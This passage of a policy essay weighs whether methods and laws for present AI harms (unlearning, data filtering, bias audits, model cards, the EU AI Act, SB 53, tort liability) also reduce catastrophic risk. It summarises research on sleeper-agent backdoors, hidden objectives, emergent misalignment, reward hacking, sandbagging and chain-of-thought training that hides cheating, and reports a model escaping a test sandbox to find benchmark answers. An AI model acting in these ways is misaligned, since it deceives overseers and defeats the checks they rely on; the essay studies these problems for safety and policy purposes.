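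The grades are not improving overall. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that few grades were above a C in the previous edition. Of the eight companies in both editions, four have since received a lower overall grade and only Meta a higher one.

### Promises to pause

Competition further weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose five companies are developing equally dangerous systems. If one stops, it bears the whole cost of stopping, but the total risk falls by a fifth at most, and by less if its engineers and customers move to the other four.

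Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told the journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that under the new policy Anthropic would consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its own pledge, and Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned theirs.

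Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but it also suits a company that would lose a great deal by pausing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety or self-interest mattered more. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support having the option of a coordinated slowdown, though no company has offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals depend on several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

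In the same month that it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction. It kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it lost the contract. So a leading developer will sometimes give up revenue to keep an ethical commitment. But a company knows how much revenue it loses with a contract, and a public refusal may win over other customers and help with recruitment. A company that pauses could lose its place among the leading developers, and customers would not reward it for avoiding a disaster.

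## Whether methods made for present harms work against catastrophic ones

A company with little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe can still use a method that someone else developed to protect privacy or reduce bias. Researchers have already adapted several such methods to catastrophic risks. But most methods for present harms only have to work most of the time, on systems that do nothing to resist them. A method for preventing a catastrophe may have to work nearly every time, while an attacker or the AI system itself tries to defeat it.

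### From deleting personal data to withholding dangerous knowledge

If a hospital trains a model on patient records and one patient later withdraws her consent, deleting her file does not remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which can take as much computation as the original training. Since about 2015, computer scientists have looked for less computationally demanding methods, known as machine unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' answers. With this method, the hospital would have to retrain only the model trained on the patient's file. A developer can also filter out personal details before training.

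The same two approaches can keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen. This is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot recall them, and users can train them to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving the dangerous material out of a model's training data would make the model safer.

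O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searched each document for words such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two such words went to a small language model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents needed no second check, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the second check and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the total. Models trained from scratch on the filtered text knew much less about the hazardous topics than models trained on unfiltered text, and did no worse on unrelated tests.

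They also attacked the models by training them further on hazardous text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with search.

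These models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and it may be harder to keep dangerous knowledge out of larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether models can infer such knowledge from harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise filter, which removes short passages and keeps the rest of the document. The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology.

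The Chinese company Moonshot has filtered the training data of a leading model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the training text and security tasks in a later stage of training, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming. It then tested whether the model could take control of programs with recently disclosed flaws when given their source code and a short hint. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

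| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This was enough to keep the model behind DeepSeek's, which fits Moonshot's aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But the released model is still good at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in tests on three simulated computer networks, it did about as well as one of Anthropic's leading closed models from June 2026.

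Filtering probably works better against biological threats than against cyberattacks. A model can write excellent software without knowing any virology, but finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A method used to protect privacy can therefore also help prevent catastrophe, but it protects against some routes to catastrophe much better than others.

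### From erasing gender to finding hidden aims

Language software of the 2010s represented each word as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found that the arrows for pairs such as "he" and "she" differed in a fairly consistent direction, and that the names of many occupations leaned towards one end or the other. To correct this, they removed the part of each arrow that lay along the gender direction. For a word's arrow *v* and a gender arrow *g* of length 1, the corrected arrow is *v* − (*v*·*g*)*g*. For example, if gender lies along the first axis, a word at (3, 4) moves to (0, 4).

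In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that stereotypically female words still clustered together after the correction, so a program could recover much of the bias. Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed a stronger method in *LEACE*. It guarantees that no linear classifier, the simplest kind of detector, can recover the erased concept, though a more complex one still might.

Researchers have since looked for honesty in the same way. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's internal activity when it was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. By adding or subtracting the difference, the researchers could make its answers more or less truthful. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) describes a lie detector built on this principle. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms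 on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence.

A model's hidden aim is harder to find than a lie. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue whatever it believed its graders would reward, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

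This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted an aim they could describe in a sentence, and one that arose by accident might be much harder to put into words. Fairness researchers can also check their work against words whose gender everyone knows, but nobody has labelled examples of an aim they have not yet discovered. In a post for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author list further criticisms of work on honesty, including that many of the lies researchers study are contrived and that a capable model might learn to evade the detectors. Like MIRI, they also worry that keeping only the models that pass such tests could leave a dangerous one that no detector catches.

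### From model cards to release decisions

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, giving its intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. One example gives results by age and gender for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

Developers now use such documents for much larger risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. According to The Decoder, Google warned in the model card for an earlier system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, that the model might be close to giving people with few resources significant help in developing weapons of mass destruction. The company took precautions and was still assessing the risk.

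Companies do not always publish these documents on time. In 2024 Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google later published a short card, which an AI governance expert called meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Even a complete card published on time only informs the decision to release a model, and someone must still be willing to stop the release because of what the card contains.

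Early tools for explaining a model's decisions highlighted the parts of a picture that had supposedly led the model to classify it as, say, a dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the model's learned settings with random numbers and found that some tools still highlighted almost the same parts. Those tools' explanations looked convincing but revealed very little about how the model worked.

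Later interpretability tools have had some influence on how companies assess unreleased models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal activity associated with recognising a test. When its researchers suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so some of its good behaviour had depended on suspecting that it was being tested. The technique is closely related to removing gender from word embeddings, and it addresses one of MIRI's main worries, that a system will behave well only during testing. It works only if researchers find all the relevant activity, and Anthropic could not be sure that it had.

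### From bias audits to tests of dangerous capabilities

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited face-analysis systems by collecting a balanced set of photographs, running them through each company's product and publishing the error rates by skin type and gender. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the audit in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies named in the first audit had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. Public audits can evidently push companies to fix a fault, but this one had little effect on companies it did not name.

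Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same basic form. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint British and American government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Part of the test compared how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

A reassuring result is harder to interpret in a test for dangerous capabilities than in an audit for present harms. An auditor who wants to know how a lending model treats typical applicants can find out from a large enough sample. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants to know the most that a model could do for a skilled and determined user. If the model fails to build a weapon, it may be unable to, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

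An advanced model can also interfere with the test, which a program that classifies faces cannot do. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model noticed that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

The part of bias audits that carries over best to catastrophic risks is having outsiders test a product and publish comparable results. The statistical methods are also easy to borrow, but they don't help if the system adjusts its behavior during the test to get a particular score.

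### Whether good behaviour spreads

Developers already train chatbots not to insult, stereotype or lie to people. If this training gives a model generally good intentions, it could also make the model less likely to help with a massacre or resist being shut down. The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to behave badly.

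Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

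Turner and colleagues (2025) produced stronger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with examples such as bad medical advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models.

Ordinary training can have similar results by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program report that it has passed a test it never ran. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. When the model began to cheat, its behaviour worsened on all six measures of misalignment they used. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with publicly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but serious misalignment appeared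 only in some of the tests.

Cheating can also spread from trivial cases to harmful ones. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, its rate of cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the behavior transfer more easily. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to take minor cheating seriously.

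Some evidence suggests that good behaviour spreads as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo most of the damage from narrow bad training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained models on little more than the principle of doing what is best for humanity. The largest models then expressed no particular desire for power, although the principle did not mention it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) examined an earlier stage of training and found that adding many documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

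These results are weaker evidence about catastrophe than they appear, because a model that denies wanting power may still seek it when it has the chance. Standard safety training on conversations made Anthropic's cheating model behave well in conversations, but the model continued to misbehave when it acted on its own as an agent. More varied safety training worked. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) got a worse result in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and one method taught the models to hide it better.

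Good behavior learned in training therefore seems to carry over most reliably to situations that resemble the training. An AI agent controlling a power grid would be in a very different situation from a chatbot answering a rude question. None of these experiments trained a model only to treat groups fairly and then checked whether it would deceive its developers, so the evidence that fairness work has this benefit is indirect.

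### Training a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small run in which training acted directly on this reasoning. The model used terms related to cheating 61% less often, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

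Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the model's vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had more than halved.

In a comparable run where training could not act on the reasoning, the model discussed cheating roughly as much at the end as at the start. That suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the first run. Neither figure comes from a released product, since the first run was not part of any production model.

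Work on present harms could easily have the same effect. If a bank's engineers penalised a lending model for mentioning an applicant's race, the model might stop mentioning it and rely on her postcode without saying so. The model would look fairer than it was, and auditors would lose their best evidence of the bias. Developers who used the same approach across a general-purpose model could also lose the ability to notice far more dangerous plans.

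Readable reasoning may disappear for other reasons too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes a method that lets OpenAI's Astra model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence of steps. This would leave less text for methods that rely on reading a model's thoughts.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A model can do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined dozens of models' results on tests of general ability into one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

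Scores on some tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge correlated strongly with model capability. A developer could raise these scores by building a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Scores on tests of social bias correlated much less with capability. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models were more dangerous because they had more of that knowledge.

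This suggests that bias will not disappear merely because models improve, which supports the case for fairness research. But it does not show that reducing bias makes a catastrophe less likely. A fairness test can measure something that is real and separate from capability but has no bearing on whether a model would help build a weapon.

The 2024 results come from models that developers have long since replaced, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues first established what a model believed and then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. Moonshot's figures are a more recent example of a danger that grows with capability, since Kimi became much better at hacking without anyone aiming for it. Hendrycks and his co-author had expected the tendency to seek power to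 grow in a similar way, because seeking power is a better strategy for a model that is more likely to succeed at it.

### How small the failure rate has to be

A bank may be satisfied with a lending model that is right 95% of the time, because it can compensate the people it wrongly rejects and correct the model. An error that causes extinction can't be corrected afterward, so methods for preventing one have to meet a higher standard. Critch's example of a million risky operations, such as handing a task to an AI system, shows how much higher that standard is.

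If each of a million independent operations is safe with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* to the power of one million. At Critch's figure of 99.99994%, about six in every ten million operations would end in disaster. The table shows how the chance that all million are safe changes with *p*.

| Chance that each operation is safe | Chance that all one million are safe |
|---|---|
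| 99.99% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 37% |
| 99.99994% | 55% |
| 99.999999% | 99% |

No method described above comes close to this failure rate. The lie detector that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers would miss 10,000 to 50,000 out of a million. Testing cannot easily establish such a low rate either. Being 95% confident that an operation fails less than six times in ten million requires about five million trials without a failure. Critch added that the world changes during the operations, so a thousand safe trials in a laboratory are a poor guide to the next million outside it.

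The calculation probably overstates the difficulty. Most tasks people give AI systems could not cause a catastrophe, however badly they went. If only a thousand operations were truly dangerous, each would need to be 99.94% safe for the same 55% chance. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model share the same faults. A fault might appear early, in a case where the damage was small, but it might also affect every copy at once.

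Imperfect methods can also work together. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in a thousand would together miss one in a billion if they fail independently. But an intelligent attacker will try to make them fail together, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they combined further training with search.

Christiano questioned whether rare, unforeseen failures are the right thing to worry about. In his reply to Critch, he wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem during training. If they are right, methods that catch only obvious faults could prevent much of that harm, provided developers act on what they find.

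## Whether rules made for present harms extend to catastrophic ones

A developer that knows how to keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data may choose not to unless a law requires it. Critch expected laws on ordinary harms to make such a law easier to pass. His example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he thought had settled whether to regulate companies' use of data at all.

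The GDPR, however, replaced a 1995 directive when it took effect in 2018, so European legislators had settled the basic question two decades earlier. A stronger law did follow a weaker one, consistent with Critch's argument, but the EU took 21 years to adopt it. California acted much faster, passing its Consumer Privacy Act, which Critch pointed out copies some of the GDPR, about a month after the GDPR took effect.

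A privacy law can also give a regulator some power over a technology its drafters did not have in mind. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Europe had an AI law, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month. But the authority could object only to how OpenAI handled personal data and to its lack of age checks. It could not have acted on a fear that the model would help someone make a pathogen.

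### How systemic risk got into the AI Act

The EU's AI Act began with *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a non-binding document that a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. It set out seven requirements, including privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had given in to industry pressure and dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens.

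In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would turn several of the seven requirements into legal duties for high-risk uses of AI. It also proposed banning social scoring by public authorities, which would restore one of Metzinger's red lines as a legal prohibition.

The proposal classified AI systems by their use. A lending model was high-risk because a bank used it to decide who got a loan. A model with no particular purpose did not fit the scheme, and the Future of Life Institute was among those who urged legislators to cover such models. National governments added some provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament went further in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for the underlying models with codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and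 the Act entered into force in August 2024.

Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Signatories to a July 2025 code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

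This is the best evidence for Critch's claim. Negotiators agreed on duties to address loss of control of AI roughly a year after ChatGPT's release because a bill about hiring, credit and policing was already halfway through the legislature. A separate bill on catastrophic risk would have had to start from the beginning, and would probably have been easier for three of the EU's largest countries to stop. Earlier law also supplied a model for the new duties. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, has required the largest online platforms since August 2023 to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections.

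However, the wish to regulate powerful models came in large part from ChatGPT, not from the ethics rules. Without ChatGPT, the Act might have had far weaker duties for general-purpose models, or none. Fairness research also contributed little to those duties, which depend on a count of computing operations and on tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The later rules took effect first

The EU has since postponed many of the Act's rules on present harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the new dates.

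| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged for most systems |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

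The AI Act's rules on present harms helped its rules on catastrophic risk become law, but they will now take effect later. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications and software that scores borrowers among the high-risk uses, and the rules for these uses have been postponed until the end of 2027. An applicant whom a lending model wrongly rejects will therefore wait until then for protection that the Commission proposed in 2021. The Commission's AI Office can already demand access to a model that might help someone make a nerve agent, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the postponement did not change those powers.

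The postponement is evidence against the idea that a first law settles the matter, since legislators changed the timetable before the high-risk rules had applied. But the same amendment added a ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. This is the kind of addition Critch had in mind, and it probably passed faster than a new law would have.

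The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can request documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Whether the office can use these powers well is less certain. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that it was adding 38 people for the work, whereas Lawfare cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Days before enforcement began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic said that its own had broken into three organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports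 that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter that urged the EU to be ready to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

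Enforcement of the rules on present harms depends more on national authorities, which are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

### State laws that began with catastrophe

California's SB 53, by contrast, grew out of a stricter bill about catastrophic risk, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left the most contested demands out of SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year later. Besides publishing the documents described earlier, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and large developers face penalties of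 up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act also dealt with catastrophic risk from the start. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it similar to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027.

The record does not show that states with privacy laws have passed more frontier safety laws, as we would expect if the first prepared the way for the second. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by November 2025, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions frontier safety laws in only three states, California, New York and Illinois, and of these only California was among the twenty. States evidently did not need a general privacy law to pass a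 frontier safety law, and in most states that had a privacy law, it has not been enough to produce one.

Earlier, narrower rules might have helped the later laws pass. Illinois has had a strict law on fingerprints and face scans since 2008, and New York City regulates hiring algorithms. But Democrats control all three states, which also regulate business fairly heavily, and this could explain both the earlier and the later laws.

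SB 53 does seem to have made further laws on catastrophic risk easier to write. In June 2026, nine months after California passed it, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, released a draft federal bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, the draft uses SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers and its casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe. So Critch may be right that a first law shapes later ones, but the effect looks strongest when the first law concerns the same danger.

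### When national security supplies the demand

In Critch's theory of governance demand, public pressure leads to regulation once researchers have shown that companies can comply. In the summer of 2026, the US government acted on frontier models for a different reason and without relying on ethics rules.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks. Companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and the order said it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for weapons and technology with military uses, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October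 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the United States now licensed models in practice.

Italy's privacy regulator had blocked ChatGPT for longer than those 19 days, though only in Italy, but the Commerce Department needed no privacy or fairness law to act. The administration behind the withdrawal was also trying to stop states from regulating AI. If a government sees a threat to national security, it can evidently restrict frontier models without first learning to regulate lending models.

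That proviso leaves out many harms. Officials who worry about foreign hackers have little reason to stop a model that would gradually displace workers and weaken voters' influence, and no reason to object to surveillance by their own side. Export controls let them act quickly, but the public never saw a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so the episode gives other developers little guidance. The AI Act is slower and has less dramatic effects, but companies can read its requirements in advance.

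### New York City's hiring audits

A present-harm rule is a useful precedent only if it works. New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few that researchers have been able to check. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use software to score or sort job applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the software, although the employer could still face a lawsuit under older discrimination law.

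New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring software to publish a summary of a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit summaries from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. They could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with a bad audit result can therefore conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and found that auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

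The city has done little to check which companies are complying. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the responsible department, which had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their test calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

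Applicants rarely know when software has rejected them, so two complaints are not a sign that it treats people fairly. A low count of reported problems could reassure officials who have no better information, as at the Texas City refinery.

Some of these weaknesses would matter less for catastrophic risk. New York City has many employers and no list of those that use hiring software, whereas a regulator can name every company that trains frontier models. But the worst weakness, that companies decide for themselves how far a rule applies, could easily recur. The signatories of the open letter to the EU had a similar worry. Developers also write their own safety frameworks under SB 53, and a framework can be so vague that nobody violates it.

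So Local Law 144 is more useful as a warning than as a basis for rules on catastrophic harms. Legislators writing a rule on dangerous capabilities would learn from it to define the covered systems by something an outsider can measure, as SB 53 and the AI Act do with computing operations, and to pay for inspectors.

### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Liability needs fewer inspectors, because the people harmed bring the case. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody is left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses these limits in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

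Suppose a company releases an AI agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company would never pay most of it. The fault that creates this danger also has a 10% chance of causing a lesser accident, in which the agent escapes its operator's control and does $10 million of damage. To make the company face the whole expected cost, a court that hears the lesser case should award punitive damages *P* such that

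0.1 × *P* = $1 billion,

which makes *P* $10 billion. Now suppose a safety measure would cost $300 million and halve the chance of catastrophe. It would also halve the punitive damages, which would save the company $500 million on average. Without Weil's rule the measure would be a waste of the owners' money, and with it they should buy it.

This is the most direct proposal for making a rule about ordinary accidents protect against catastrophic ones. It also gives developers the right incentive, because they pay less by reducing the danger rather than by completing paperwork.

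The main objection is that the award depends on a probability nobody knows. In the example, damages would be $100 billion if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but $1 billion if it chose 1 in a million. Expert witnesses would disagree by at least that much, given that MIRI's leaders and many other researchers differ about the chance of extinction by far more than a factor of ten. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has to make a similar judgment, and a rough estimate may still be better than zero, the figure courts now use for this part of the risk.

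American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The ratio in the example is 1,000 to 1. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages, and its expected cost would be $9 million, less than 1% of the risk it had imposed. A small developer might be unable to pay even a permitted award, so Weil would also require insurance.

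The proposal also works only if the lesser accident happens first. That is plausible for a careless agent or a model that helps an incompetent terrorist, but much less plausible for the system MIRI fears, which would behave well until it could take control, leaving courts with no earlier case to hear. European politics has also been moving away from liability for AI harm. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a directive it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier to sue over such harm.

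### The fight over state laws

Rules on present harms may also help politically, by creating organisations that know how to defend a law. Since 2025, repeated attempts to override state AI laws have brought consumer advocates, children's groups and people worried about extinction onto the same side.

The first attempt, in May 2025, was a clause in a House Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, led 77 organisations against it. Its partners included Encode, a youth group that later co-sponsored SB 53. Opponents cited discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks" in the same sentence of another letter, circulated by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). The Senate rejected the clause 99 to 1.

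In December 2025 President Trump moved against state AI laws again, this time by executive order. Under the order, states that regulated AI could lose federal funds, according to Senator Chris Murphy's office, which announced a Senate bill to repeal it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move against those laws since then.

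The draft by Obernolte and Trahan was a harder test for the alliance because it offered new federal duties on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on AI model development for three years. The alliance still opposed it. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft disastrous. More than 130 groups, including unions, signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Over 200 state lawmakers warned that it would also override laws against discriminatory AI, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards. The Alliance for Secure AI, which worries mainly about advanced AI, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed it.

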